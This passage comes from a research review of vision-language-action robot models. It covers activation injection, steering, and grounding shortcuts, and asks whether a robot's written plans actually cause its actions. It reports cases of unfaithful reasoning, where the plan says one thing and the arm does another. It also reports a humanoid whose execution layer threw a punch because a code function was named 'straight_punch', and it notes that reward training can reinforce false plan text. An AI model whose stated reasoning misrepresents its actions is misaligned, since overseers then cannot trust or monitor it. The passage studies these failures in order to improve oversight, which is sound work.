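The cosine is 1 when two actions point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The override rate is the share of cases that favour A once the near-ties are gone:

$$OR = \Pr\big[\Delta_t > 0.05 \,\big|\, |\Delta_t| > 0.05\big]$$

A step with cosines of 0.70 with A and 0.20 with B counts as following A. A step with cosines of 0.62 and 0.60 counts as a tie, and the rate excludes ties. Excluding them makes little difference for π0.5, where only 0.3% of steps were ties, but a large difference for some other models. The table gives percentages.

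| Model | Followed A, ties excluded | Followed A, ties included | Completed B |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 2.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4 | 77.9 | 5.0 |
| X-VLA | 99.8 | 52.8 | 0.0 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0 | 6.7 | 0.0 |
| SmolVLA | 52.1 | 52.1 | 0.0 |

X-VLA is a model of about a billion parameters built to control many kinds of robot. Ties made up 60% of its steps, so its 99.8% covers only the other 40% or so. The tie-included figures for X-VLA and GR00T N1.5 are based on the gripper's velocity rather than the model's actions. Comparing actions gives 39.5% for X-VLA.

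The content of the recording matters. When Grant and colleagues injected random activations of the same size into π0.5, its actions were closer to task A in 45.5% of 200 episodes, about what chance would give. An equal mix of recorded and live activations still redirected the arm in 34 of 35 episodes.

When Grant and colleagues shuffled the order of the recorded steps, the override rate only fell from 100% to 87%. The measure therefore gives high scores to movements that generally resemble task A, even if the arm doesn't retrace the path in order. They also compared the shape of the whole path, allowing for differences in speed. By this measure, the path was closer to A's in 90.7% of LIBERO-Goal episodes but in only 45.8% of 24 long-task episodes. They attribute the low figure to injected episodes that ended early.

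### What a forced replay can show

The 99.6% follows almost automatically from the choice of layers. After the last two layers, nothing in π0.5's action expert looks at the scene again, so the recording determines the model's output. Grant and colleagues' own analysis of the sampling noise makes this clear. Let $\epsilon_A$ be the random starting values in task A and $S$ the sum of the steps that turn them into an action. Then $a_A = \epsilon_A + S$. The injection fixes $S$, so a run that starts from different noise $\epsilon_B$ ends at

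$$\epsilon_B + S = a_A + (\epsilon_B - \epsilon_A)$$

If the noise for one joint was −0.2 and the action was 0.8, then $S$ is 0.8 − (−0.2) = 1.0, and starting from noise of 0.3 gives 0.3 + 1.0 = 1.3. The formula doesn't include task B's scene. When the researchers reused the original noise in simulation, the model reproduced task A's action exactly.

They also reused the noise in all their injections on a real arm, because mismatched noise had weakened the effect there. The arm ran a π0.5 model trained on seven tabletop tasks. When they injected the recording of a block-stacking task, the arm stacked the blocks in 26 of 26 trials, although the instruction was to put a soft toy in a bowl. When they swapped the two tasks, it did the toy task in 18 of 26 trials, and in the others it reached for the toy but failed to grasp it. Without injection, it never did the recorded task.

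Next, the object in the recorded task was moved by 10–15 cm. In all 50 trials, the gripper went to the old position, closed on either empty air or whatever block was now there, and released. When two blocks had swapped places, the arm stacked them smoothly but in the wrong colour order.

Without injection, though, the same policy went to the moved object, so the fixed coordinates came from the recording, as Grant and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment shows that the last layers specify a particular movement, as one would expect just before the model outputs it. It doesn't show that π0.5 replays stored movements without injection, but Grant and colleagues offer these replays as an explanation of why VLA models fail when objects move.

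Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's lower override rate to its layers alternating between input from the vision-language model and input from the other action tokens. But SmolVLA's software let them overwrite only part of each layer's output, so the live scene could still influence the movement. This weaker intervention could account for some or all of the difference. Within SmolVLA, injecting into the action expert redirected the arm in 78.6% of cases. Injecting into the vision-language model redirected it in 25.6% of cases and mostly made it stall.

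### Sparse autoencoders and steering

Injection replaces everything a layer has computed. To change one concept at a time, researchers first have to find it among the activations, where each number usually contributes to many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features from a much longer list. Grant and colleagues use this form:

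$$z = \mathrm{TopK}_{64}\big(W(h-b)\big), \qquad \hat h = W^{\top} z + b$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations for one token, $W$ and $b$ are learned, and TopK keeps the 64 largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat h$ as close to $h$ as possible. Each token in π0.5's action expert has 1,024 activations. An autoencoder with eight times as many features would have 8,192, and would use 64 of them to describe each token.

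To find a feature for "bowl", researchers look for one that is more active in tasks with a bowl than in tasks without one. They can then steer the robot by changing the feature's value and adding the difference back to the activations:

$$h' = h + W^{\top}(z' - z)$$

If the bowl feature has a value of 3, setting it to zero subtracts three times the feature's direction from $h$, and doubling it adds the same amount. Multiplying a feature can't introduce a concept that is absent, because an inactive feature stays at zero.

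Grant and colleagues trained more than 520 autoencoders and found features for 79 concepts, but few of the features could be used to turn a single behaviour on or off cleanly. Depending on the model, removing a single feature had no effect on success in 28% to 92% of cases. In π0.5's action expert, many of the other removals made the robot fail almost completely. Reconstructing the activations well also wasn't enough to keep the robot working. When the researchers averaged over the 50 action tokens before encoding, the autoencoders still captured over 95% of the variation in the activations, but π0.5's success rate fell to about 3%, compared with 81% when each token was encoded separately.

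According to Grant and colleagues' review, other researchers have had some success with steering. Häon and colleagues changed a robot's speed and how high it lifted objects by fixing the values of individual neurons. On a real robot, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues used autoencoder features to influence which object π0.5 chose when it had no instruction. Miao and colleagues raised success in three models by pushing one layer's activations towards those typical of successful episodes.

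Editing a model's internal activations can make up for a missing instruction. Grant and colleagues gave π0.5 a string of filler words, then edited the activations in an early layer of its vision-language model by adding the average difference the real instruction would have made. The robot completed the chosen LIBERO-Goal task in 113 of 150 episodes, compared with 12 with no edit, 6 with a random edit of the same size, and 139 with the real instruction. Similar edits worked in SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T N1.5, but not in OpenVLA-OFT.

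These edits left the rest of the model free to respond to the scene, so they are better evidence of how the model normally works than the full replays. However, they supplied a goal where none existed, and the researchers didn't test whether an edit could override a competing instruction. It is also hard to separate an object from its usual place by steering. Grant and colleagues point out that the two always occur together in training, so a feature that seems to represent the ketchup may represent the spot where the ketchup stood.

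### Two routes from the instruction to the arm

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang and colleagues tested whether models reach for the requested object or for the place where it used to be. In five LIBERO-Object scenes, they swapped the object with another and left the instruction unchanged. Five of their six models first closed the gripper at the object's old place in 796 of 800 episodes and never on the object itself. The sixth, π0.5, went to the old place in 121 of 200 episodes and to the moved object in 42.

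This test doesn't distinguish a scene shortcut from an instruction shortcut, because both lead to the old place. Their test with changed requests does, and in it the π models mostly used the instruction shortcut, while the other three mostly used the scene shortcut. Grant and colleagues found that when π0.5 was given "do not" followed by a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 episodes, which also suggests that it uses the instruction as a cue for a familiar task.

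Why does π0.5 sometimes find the moved object when the others never do? Zhang and colleagues investigated this with attention masks. Attention assigns every available token a score $s_i$ and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

An attention mask removes chosen tokens from the sum. Suppose an action token gives the image 50% of its attention, the instruction 30% and the other action tokens 20%. If a researcher masks the instruction, the image gets 71% and the other action tokens 29%. The instruction is still in the input, and other tokens can still use it, so it can still affect the action token through them.

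In π0.5, the instruction can reach the movement in two ways. Image tokens read the words, and action tokens then read the image tokens. Zhang and colleagues call this the grounding pathway, since it can connect a name to a part of the image. Action tokens also read the words themselves, which is the direct pathway. The researchers blocked each in turn, with these results for 200 episodes per row:

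| Model | Blocked pathway | First closed on moved object | First closed at its old place | Completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | None | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| π0.5 | Grounding | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| π0.5 | Direct | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| π0.5 | Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |
| π0 | None | 0 | 197 | 0 |
| π0 | Grounding | 0 | 126 | 22 |
| π0 | Direct | 0 | 198 | 0 |

The count of 29 is lower than the earlier 42 because it leaves out two scenes in which the moved object stood where another object had stood in training, since a robot could reach it there by repeating a movement it learned in training. The last column includes those scenes, so it can exceed the number of times the gripper closed on the moved object.

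With the grounding pathway blocked, π0.5 never reached the moved object, so the model does use what it finds in the image. With the direct pathway blocked, it reached the object more than twice as often as with both pathways intact, so the direct pathway was pulling the arm away from it. Blocking both removed most of this increase, so the additional reaches depended on the grounding pathway. A repeat with 250 episodes per condition gave much the same result.

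Another experiment tested what the direct pathway carries by giving the image tokens and the action tokens different instructions. The image tokens read the actual task, which was to fetch the orange juice, while the action tokens read an instruction for a second object. In 16 of 50 episodes, the gripper went to where the second object had been during training. It never went there when the action tokens read the orange juice instruction or no instruction. The words that the action tokens read directly can therefore send the arm to a location learned in training.

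This conflict doesn't show in the original scenes, because finding an object and remembering its place lead to the same movement. With the direct pathway blocked, π0.5 still reached the requested object in 199 of 200 episodes in these scenes. According to Zhang and colleagues, *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) had similarly found that π0.5-style direct access to the instruction made little difference to success on the original LIBERO tasks, while disrupting the exchange between images and words could do far more damage.

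### Pathway-separated guidance

Zhang and colleagues turned the two cuts into a correction that works while the robot runs and requires no further training. π0.5 generates a movement by repeatedly estimating a velocity $v$, the direction in which to adjust its current guess. At each step, the method calculates two more velocities from the same guess: $v_{\setminus g}$ with the grounding pathway blocked and $v_{\setminus d}$ with the direct pathway blocked. The differences show what each pathway contributes:

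$$v_g = v - v_{\setminus g}, \qquad v_d = v - v_{\setminus d}$$

The corrected velocity adds more of the grounding contribution and takes away some of the direct one:

$$v' = v + a\,v_g - b\,v_d$$

With $b = 1$, the direct contribution disappears completely, because substituting $v_d = v - v_{\setminus d}$ gives

$$v' = v_{\setminus d} + a\,v_g$$

Suppose the model's velocity is −0.4, where positive numbers point towards the moved object and negative ones towards its old place. Suppose also that blocking grounding changes the velocity to −0.5, and blocking the direct pathway changes it to −0.1. Grounding then contributes $v_g = 0.1$, and the direct pathway contributes $v_d = -0.3$. With the researchers' settings of $a = 5$ and $b = 1$, the adjusted velocity is $-0.4 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.4$, so the arm moves towards the object.

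An earlier method, CAG, amplifies the effect of the whole instruction, which can also strengthen an instruction shortcut. It computes $v' = v + w(v - v_\varnothing)$, where $v_\varnothing$ is the velocity without an instruction. If $v_\varnothing$ is −0.2 in the same example and $w = 1$, the result is −0.6, which pushes the arm more strongly toward the old place. With CAG, π0.5 reached the moved alphabet soup in 5 of 50 episodes, down from 21.

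On LIBERO-Object with moved objects, pathway-separated guidance raised the share of episodes in which π0.5 reached the requested object from 22.0% to 52.6%, and its success rate from 16.6% to 40.8%. Success on the original tasks fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%. The researchers had chosen the settings using some of the tasks and starting states that were also used in the evaluation. On episodes where both were new, success still rose from 13.9% to 28.2%. The extra calculations increased the time needed for each new chunk from about 0.16 to about 0.25 seconds.

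The method can only amplify grounding that already exists. It didn't help π0.5 find the BBQ sauce, whose name hardly affects where the model's attention goes. On π0, it produced 6 reaches in 500 episodes and no successes.

The robot's success also depends on how far the object has moved. In LIBERO-Goal scenes, unmodified π0.5 reached every object that had moved less than 20 cm, but only 24% of those that had moved more than 30 cm. Guidance raised that 24% to 50%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that images from near the gripper help the robot adjust a movement but come too late to redirect it to a distant object. This would also explain why the policy on Grant and colleagues' real arm found an object 10–15 cm from its usual place when nobody interfered with the model.

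### Is grounding lost, unused or overridden?

For π0.5, "overridden" fits the masking experiments best. For the other models, the evidence comes instead from Zhang and colleagues, who measured attention from the object's name to the part of the image showing the object after it has moved, relative to an average part of the image. They then named a different object and measured attention to the same part again.

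| Model | Reached moved object | Attention, object named | Attention, another object named |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 42 of 200 | 6.4 | 1.3 |
| π0 | 0 of 200 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| π0-FAST | 0 of 200 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0 of 100 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| SmolVLA | 0 of 200 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Changing which object the instruction names has little effect in OpenVLA-OFT and SmolVLA. π0 gives the requested object less attention than it gives an average part of the image. These models seem either to have lost much of the ability to find a named object or never to have acquired it.

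The three π models all start from PaliGemma, whose attention follows an object when it is moved. After general robot training, and before any fine-tuning on the small LIBERO benchmark, π0.5 still had this ability but π0 and π0-FAST had lost it. Fine-tuning on LIBERO is therefore not the main reason the models differ.

Attention alone is weak evidence, so Zhang and colleagues also tried changing only the object's name and measured how much the image tokens changed. In π0.5, the tokens that show the two named objects changed 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the other image tokens. In π0, they changed only about half as much as the others.

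Grant and colleagues argue that grounding is intact in all the models they tested and that the fault lies later, in the part that generates movements. Their evidence is that probes identify the type of instruction with over 99% accuracy, but a model could encode the type of instruction without locating the object in the image. They also report that changing the object's name didn't significantly change where π0.5's gripper ended up, and conclude that the name starts the task without determining the destination. This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, who found that the name often determines where the gripper first closes. The results may differ because the two studies measured the gripper's position at different points in the task. Every LIBERO-Object task ends at the basket, so the final position reveals little about which object the arm went to first.

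Some information that a probe finds may still be unused, meaning that it has no effect on the robot's movement. But π0.5's grounding as a whole does affect movement, since blocking that pathway eliminated every reach to a moved object.

The route information takes through the model also depends on the architecture. In *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026), Swann, Papillon and colleagues patched activations in three VLA models: π0.5, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot. In the two Molmo models, the image tokens come before the instruction and can't attend to it, so patching them had no effect when only the instruction differed. Early layers carried the object's identity in the noun that names it, and later layers spread its location across the text tokens. Zhang and colleagues' grounding pathway doesn't exist in these models, and blocking the action tokens from attending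 to the text would remove the object's location along with any shortcut.

### Different models trained on the same demonstrations

Training data doesn't seem to be the only cause of shortcuts, since models trained on the same demonstrations can behave differently. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) used two LIBERO-Spatial tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle, much as in Xing and colleagues' experiments. They then paired each task's instruction with the other task's camera angle. When the two angles differed most, π0 and π0.5 followed the camera angle instead of the instruction in 99% and 100% of these episodes. SmolVLA never did, although it completed the requested task in only 10%. When the researchers replaced SmolVLA's vision-language model with an older one, it followed the camera angle in 45%.

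To see where this happens, they compared the final activations in a crossed test, $h$, with the model's average activations for the two familiar combinations. One average, $c_{\text{task}}$, comes from the combination with the requested task, and the other, $c_{\text{cue}}$, from the one with the same camera angle. The *action margin* is

$$m = \frac{\lVert h - c_{\text{task}}\rVert - \lVert h - c_{\text{cue}}\rVert}{\lVert c_{\text{task}} - c_{\text{cue}}\rVert}$$

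If $h$ is 3 units from the task average and 1 unit from the cue average, and the averages are 4 units apart, the margin is 0.5. A positive value means the model is closer to following the camera. The margin can be calculated without any complete attempts by the robot, yet it correlated with how often models took the shortcut across 21 combinations of model and camera difference (rank correlation 0.83).

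The researchers then masked one source of information at a time, layer by layer. In all three models, the images shifted the activations towards the shortcut in the early layers. In SmolVLA, the words shifted them back in later layers. In the models prone to the shortcut, the words either had a weak corrective effect or shifted the activations further towards the shortcut.

The proposed remedy, *task scrubbing*, makes the visual cue less reliable during training. An extra classifier is trained to identify the task from the image tokens, while the visual part of the network is trained to make it fail. This keeps changing the cue's form, so the instruction becomes easier for the model to use than the cue. The table shows percentages before and after scrubbing, averaged over three training runs.

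| Model | Took the shortcut | Succeeded in crossed tests | Succeeded in familiar tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0 → 0 | 10 → 73 | 62 → 74 |
| SmolVLA, older vision-language model | 45 → 0 | 4 → 64 | 37 → 66 |
| MiniVLA | 100 → 0 | 0 → 26 | 50 → 44 |
| π0 | 99 → 0 | 0 → 48 | 70 → 69 |
| π0.5 | 100 → 28 | 0 → 28 | 66 → 45 |

In real-robot tests before scrubbing, SmolVLA with the older vision-language model placed a cup according to the cup's colour and the background in every crossed trial. After scrubbing, it followed the instruction in all of them.

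Linear probes could still identify the task from the image tokens after scrubbing, so the cue was still there. Penalising attention to the images was less effective than scrubbing. By the researchers' measure of language influence, the words then dominated, but π0 still took the shortcut in 68% of crossed episodes.

π0.5 was the least reliable case. One of its three training runs still followed the camera about 90% of the time, and its success in familiar tests fell. Gerigk and colleagues also chose the strength of the scrubbing for each model partly by its success in crossed tests, which makes the results somewhat optimistic, and they never trained on more than two tasks at once.

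Although SmolVLA resisted the camera shortcut, its public LIBERO version usually took the scene shortcut in Zhang and colleagues' tests. A diagnosis of one trained model may therefore not hold for the same architecture trained on other demonstrations.

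## Does a robot's stated reasoning explain its actions?

Some VLA models write a plan in words before the robot moves. Reading the plan seems an easier way to learn what the robot is about to do than patching or masking activations, which requires access to the model's internals, but the robot doesn't always follow the plan. Asked to put the alphabet soup and the butter in the basket, such a model might write that it now needs to pick up the soup. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case in which the plan was correct but the arm grasped the cream cheese.

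### How a model learns to write plans

A demonstration usually has one instruction for the whole task. To train a reasoning VLA model, developers divide each demonstration into steps and add a written plan for each step. Wu and colleagues used Gemini to write these plans from videos, checked them by hand, and fine-tuned π0 on the result. The loss is a weighted sum of two parts:

$$L = \lambda_r\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid o, r_{\text{last}}, \ell)\big] + \lambda_a\Big[-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, r, \ell)\Big]$$

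Here $r$ is the annotated plan for the current step, $r_{\text{last}}$ is the previous plan, and the other symbols mean the same as in behaviour cloning. For π0, the flow-matching loss replaces the second bracket. Wu and colleagues set both weights to 0.5.

The first bracket rewards predicting the annotated plan, and the second rewards predicting the demonstrated action. The model receives the plan when it predicts the action, but it can ignore the plan, just as it can ignore the instruction in LIBERO-Object. The annotated plan always matches what the person did, so a model that would fetch the soup even if the plan said "cream cheese" incurs no extra loss.

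Wu and colleagues' model always wrote a correct plan on the ten tasks it was trained on. Most of its failures came from its movements.

### Useful reasoning and faithful reasoning

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which truthfully reflects the process that produced the action. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful. For instance, learning to write plans might teach a network to recognise objects better, even if the network then chooses its movements without using the plan.

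Agreement between text and action isn't enough to show faithfulness. *OneTwoVLA* (2025), whose training recipe Wu and colleagues adapted, reports that the robot's actions consistently matched its reasoning even when the reasoning was wrong. If the text gave the wrong location for the food, the arm reached there. But a single mistake in processing the image could cause both errors.

A better test is to replace the reasoning text, keep everything else the same, and see whether the action changes, which is the same logic as activation patching. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this with VLA models that drive simulated cars. As a control, they replaced each model's text with an identical copy, and the predicted path didn't change at all.

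Of the three models tested, ORION had the closest agreement between text and action. On an empty road, inserting a text that ORION had written before braking shortened the distance the model planned to cover in the next three seconds by an average of 0.44 metres. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 metres, and the word "depicts" repeated many times shortened it by 0.85 metres. The text therefore affected the model's plan, but not through its meaning.

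Alpamayo 1.5's text agreed with its actions less often but had more sensible effects on them. Text about a pedestrian or a stopped car shortened the distance it planned to travel over two seconds by 0.35 and 0.39 metres respectively, while text calling for acceleration lengthened it by 0.08 metres. When the researchers kept inserting the stopped-car text as the car drove, it travelled 20.1 metres less in 5.9 seconds. These effects would probably be smaller on real roads, because Alpamayo's developers trained it on real footage, so the simulated images were unfamiliar.

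### Choosing a movement that fits the plan

Wu and colleagues call the mismatch between a written plan and the physical outcome of the actions the *embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap*. They measure it as

$$L_{\text{align}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[R(o_{t:t+H},\, r)\big]$$

where $o_{t:t+H}$ is what the cameras and joint sensors record while the robot carries out the step, and $R$ scores whether this fulfils the plan $r$. If $R$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and seven attempts in ten succeed, the loss is −0.7. This measure also counts clumsiness. A robot that reaches for the soup because of its plan and then drops it has a gap between plan and outcome, although its plan may have been perfectly faithful.

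SEAL reduces the gap between a robot's stated plan and its actions without further training. The model writes a plan and proposes ten action sequences for it. A simulator predicts the outcome of each, and a separate vision-language model, GPT-4o, compares the first and last images with the plan. The robot executes the first sequence that passes this check.

This works only if the model sometimes proposes the right movement, because extra proposals don't help if it never does. If each proposal has an independent probability $p$ of fulfilling the plan, at least one of $K$ proposals does so with probability $1-(1-p)^K$, which is 89% for $p = 0.2$ and $K = 10$.

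SEAL succeeded in 94% to 97% of episodes on familiar tasks and improved on earlier methods by up to 15% on new combinations of familiar steps. With a different background and camera viewpoint, its success rate was only 45%, still the highest of the four methods tested. All these tests took place in simulation, where SEAL could try out each proposed movement in a copy of the environment. A real robot would need a learned world model or a detailed digital copy of the room, either of which would predict outcomes less accurately. SEAL also can't correct a wrong plan, since it selects whichever movement fulfils the plan.

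### Training on outcomes

Another approach is to reward the model when the plan and the movements together complete the task. In *DeepThinkVLA*, Yin, Lin and colleagues (2025) first trained a model on 273,465 LIBERO images with written plans, then used reinforcement learning in simulation. They rewarded each rollout for completing the task and gave a small reward for correctly formatted text, but did not reward the content of the reasoning.

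The method runs the same task several times and compares the rewards. If $R_i$ is the reward for rollout $i$, every word and every action in that rollout gets the same score:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

If one rollout in four succeeds, it scores 1.73 and the other three score −0.58 each, ignoring the formatting reward. Training then makes everything in the successful rollout more likely, including any false sentence in its plan.

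To test whether the reasoning helped the robot adapt, Yin and colleagues limited the movement of the simulated arm's joints, so the arm had to carry out the same plans with different movements. In the rows marked "plan hidden", they replaced the plan with placeholders before the model generated the movements.

| Model | Normal success (%) | Success with limited joints (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
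| π0-FAST, no reasoning | 85.5 | 53.9 | 31.6 |
| DeepThinkVLA, supervised only | 96.8 | 64.8 | 32.0 |
| DeepThinkVLA, supervised only, plan hidden | 96.4 | 60.5 | 35.9 |
| DeepThinkVLA, after reinforcement learning | 97.0 | 72.6 | 24.4 |
| DeepThinkVLA, after reinforcement learning, plan hidden | 96.5 | 68.8 | 27.7 |

With supervised training alone, success fell as much as it did without any reasoning. Yin and colleagues conclude that the supervised model had learned only the style of the annotations, and that reinforcement learning made the model's reasoning affect its actions.

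The paper's table only partly supports this claim. When the robot's joints were limited, hiding the plan lowered the success rate by 4.3 percentage points before reinforcement learning and by 3.8 points after it, so the plan mattered about equally in both versions. Reinforcement learning made the robot more robust, but mostly not through the text it wrote, since most of the improvement also appeared with the plan hidden, where success rose from 60.5% to 68.8%.

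Training with plans did improve performance. Under normal conditions, a version trained with the same reinforcement learning but without plans scored 93.8%. The version trained with plans scored 97.0% with its plan visible and 96.5% with it hidden. Most of the benefit therefore didn't depend on the plan written at run time, which is consistent with functional but unfaithful reasoning.

### When the text does steer DeepThinkVLA

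Replacing the plan with random text had a bigger effect than hiding it. Success fell to 85.1% on average and to 60.2% on LIBERO-Goal. Yin and colleagues suggest that the model uses the plan when there is one and otherwise relies on the images.

Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, examined LIBERO-Goal more closely because its scene doesn't reveal the task. They swapped object names in the instruction, the reasoning or both, for example changing "turn on the stove" to "turn on the cream cheese box". When the instruction was wrong and the model reasoned from it, success fell by 85.8 points. Inserting the reasoning the model would have written for the correct instruction recovered 47.8 of those points. When the instruction was correct but the reasoning was wrong, success fell by 20.8 points. The reasoning therefore influenced the robot's actions on LIBERO-Goal,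 although a wrong instruction did more damage than wrong reasoning.

Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, tried to correct reasoning while the model was still writing it. They ask whether errors in the text can be found and fixed (correctability) and whether fixing them changes the robot's behaviour as intended (actionability). Their method, TRUST, uses a second model to estimate after each word or word fragment whether the finished reasoning will be correct. If the estimate falls below a threshold, TRUST adjusts the probabilities of the ten likeliest continuations $w$:

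$$\pi'(w) \propto \pi(w)\, e^{\beta\,(g(w)-\bar g)}$$

Here $g(w)$ is the estimated log-odds of correct reasoning after continuation $w$, $\bar g$ is the average of $g$ over the ten continuations, and $\beta$ sets how strongly $g$ changes their probabilities. Suppose there were only two continuations, "holding" with probability 0.7 and "approaching" with probability 0.3, and $g$ were 0.2 higher for "approaching". With $\beta = 10$, the probability of "approaching" would rise from 0.3 to 0.76.

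In Alpamayo 1.5, TRUST raised the share of correct reasoning from 75.9% to 90.0%. The collision rate fell from 15.3% to 10.7% on the 300 most difficult of 888 simulated drives, but only from 16.2% to 15.3% across all 888, a drop that could be due to chance.

DeepThinkVLA's statements about whether the gripper was holding something improved just as clearly, from 69.3% to 90.2% correct, but its task success did not improve (78.9% before, 78.3% after). Without TRUST, when the text announced a grasp or a release, the gripper's fingers moved as announced in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9%, and moved less than 2 mm in 76.1%. Many of the cases with little movement may be harmless, because the measurement covered only the next ten steps and the arm may still have been on its way to the object. The opposite movements are harder to explain, and after the text announced a release, the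 gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened.

In 100 further episodes, the success rate was 86% with the model's own reasoning, 89% with correct reasoning, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no reasoning. These differences are too small to distinguish from chance.

This seems to contradict Trinh and colleagues, but the two experiments differ in what other information the model could use. Karnik and colleagues left the instruction correct and tested all four LIBERO suites, in most of which the scene largely determines the task. If wrong object names lower success by about 21 points on LIBERO-Goal and have no effect elsewhere, the average falls by only about 5 points, too little to detect reliably with 100 episodes. The gibberish result is harder to reconcile with the 60.2% that Yin and colleagues found with random text, and may depend on the kind of random text each group used.

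### Training a critic of faithfulness

Foutter and colleagues tried to make driving models more faithful by rewarding consistency. They first compared versions of Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning on 200 scenes and found that the predicted path often improved even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

One model writes a description of the scene, a justification and a driving decision, then predicts a path. Its developers check whether the description fits the camera image, the justification fits the description, the decision fits the justification, and the path fits both the decision and the justification. A result counts as consistent only if it passes all five checks. If a model passed each check 90% of the time, independently of the others, only 59% of its results would be consistent.

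A critic called Pinocchio learned to make these judgements from Gemini's labels, and its balanced accuracy was 0.87. The reward for reinforcement learning combines the error of the predicted path with the logarithm of the critic's probability that each check passes. A check with a 90% probability of passing lowers the reward by about 0.1, and one with a 10% probability lowers it by 2.3. The table shows results for about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany, while the training data came from the United States.

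| Training | Passed all five checks (%) | Path fits justification (%) | Path error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 27.7 | 43.2 | 6.12 |
| Rewarded for an accurate path | 43.4 | 59.1 | 4.17 |
| Rewarded by a general vision-language model | 57.5 | 64.8 | 4.28 |
| Rewarded by Pinocchio | 61.4 | 71.1 | 4.32 |

Pinocchio made the reasoning more consistent but slightly reduced accuracy. Gemini supplied the labels for the critic and also evaluated the results, so part of the gain may reflect Gemini's criteria. The models also only predicted paths and did not control a vehicle.

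In a harder test, the researchers edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. In one scene, the model rewarded only for an accurate path wrote that it should slow down but planned to speed up. The Pinocchio-trained model responded properly in both text and path in about five scenes (7.6%), and Alpamayo 1.5 in about three (4.6%). Both rates are very low, and the counts are too small to establish a difference between the models.

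Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass every check and still compute its path without using the text. They also argue that any mechanistically faithful model, one whose text determines its actions, must pass them. This argument assumes that the text affects actions through its meaning, but ORION's response to "depicts" shows that text can affect a path in other ways.

### Robots with separate language and movement models

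Many commercial robots use a large language model to interpret the user's words and a smaller execution layer to turn its output into movements, rather than a single VLA model. Mismatches between text and action can therefore arise when output passes from one to the other. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four such robots in *Lost Between Mind, Model Collaboration, and Motion*.

In one case, a user asked a Unitree G1 humanoid for a piece of Python code containing the name "straight_punch". The user explained that the function only printed text, and the large model correctly treated the request as a programming task. The execution layer found the name in the reply and matched it to a built-in movement, and the robot threw a punch. Huang and colleagues analysed the robots' software and suggest that such layers can rely on simple pattern matching, which doesn't distinguish a command from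 text that looks like one. They attribute the problem to developers training the model and the execution layer separately, with different objectives.

Such translation errors accounted for 78 of the 1,388 failures they classified (5.6%), and 46 of those came from setups in which the researchers had connected Gemini Robotics ER 2 to the robots themselves. In another 70 failures, the large model misread a remark as a request to act. In the remaining 1,240 (89.3%), it understood the words but added a goal the user had never expressed, such as dancing because someone mentioned music. An automated search for failures produced all these cases, so the figures don't measure how often each kind would occur in ordinary use.

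In the punching example, the large model's reasoning would have looked harmless to a reader, who could have found the error only by looking at the command that the execution layer sent to the motors.

### When a plan is evidence about the next action

A robot's stated plan can predict its actions if the two reliably match, but editing the plan will correct the robot only if the text also causes the actions. A plan that doesn't cause the actions can still predict them well in familiar scenes, where the same images lead to both, but fail in unfamiliar scenes, where a warning would be most useful. *Say the Same, Act Differently* (2026) describes models that produce text and action from the same internal activations, and reports that the action can change while the text stays the same.

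The evidence is strongest when researchers have replaced the text in the same model, on similar tasks, and the robot's behaviour changed as the new text called for, while scrambled text did not have the same effect. Alpamayo 1.5 comes closest to meeting this standard, but *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) points out that the model's reasoning still contains errors and that even correct reasoning can lead to a worse path. DeepThinkVLA's text influences its actions when the scene leaves the goal open, but it predicts the gripper's movements poorly. When the gripper moved after the text had announced a grasp or a release, it moved as announced only 37.5% of the time and did the opposite in the remaining cases. A monitor for a model like this has to check the predicted movement itself.

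## What goes wrong when a robot is trained on a reward?

Reinforcement learning scores a robot's own attempts at a task instead of comparing its movements with a person's. Developers usually start from a policy that already imitates people, because a policy that moved at random would almost never complete a task and so would have little to learn from.

They add this stage because demonstrations are expensive and a policy trained only on them does poorly in situations they don't cover. The gains can be large. In *SimpleVLA-RL*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2025) trained OpenVLA-OFT on one demonstration of each of LIBERO's ten long tasks, and it succeeded in about 17% of episodes. After reinforcement learning in simulation, it succeeded in 91.7%.

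### Where the reward comes from

In a simulator, a program can check whether an attempt meets the task's formal condition. SimpleVLA-RL bases its reward only on this check. An attempt scores 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and every action in the attempt gets that same score.

A real kitchen has no built-in program to score a robot's attempts. People can watch and score each attempt, but this is slow. Engineers can also write a rule for each task, such as one that tracks coloured pixels in part of the camera image, but these rules break easily. Researchers instead train reward models, which take a video of the attempt and the instruction and output a score. To save time on the robot, some also let the policy practise inside a world model, which generates video for a reward model to score.

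A simulator check covers only the conditions that somebody wrote down. A reward model can misjudge what a video shows, and a world model can generate a video of something that would never have happened.

### Specification gaming

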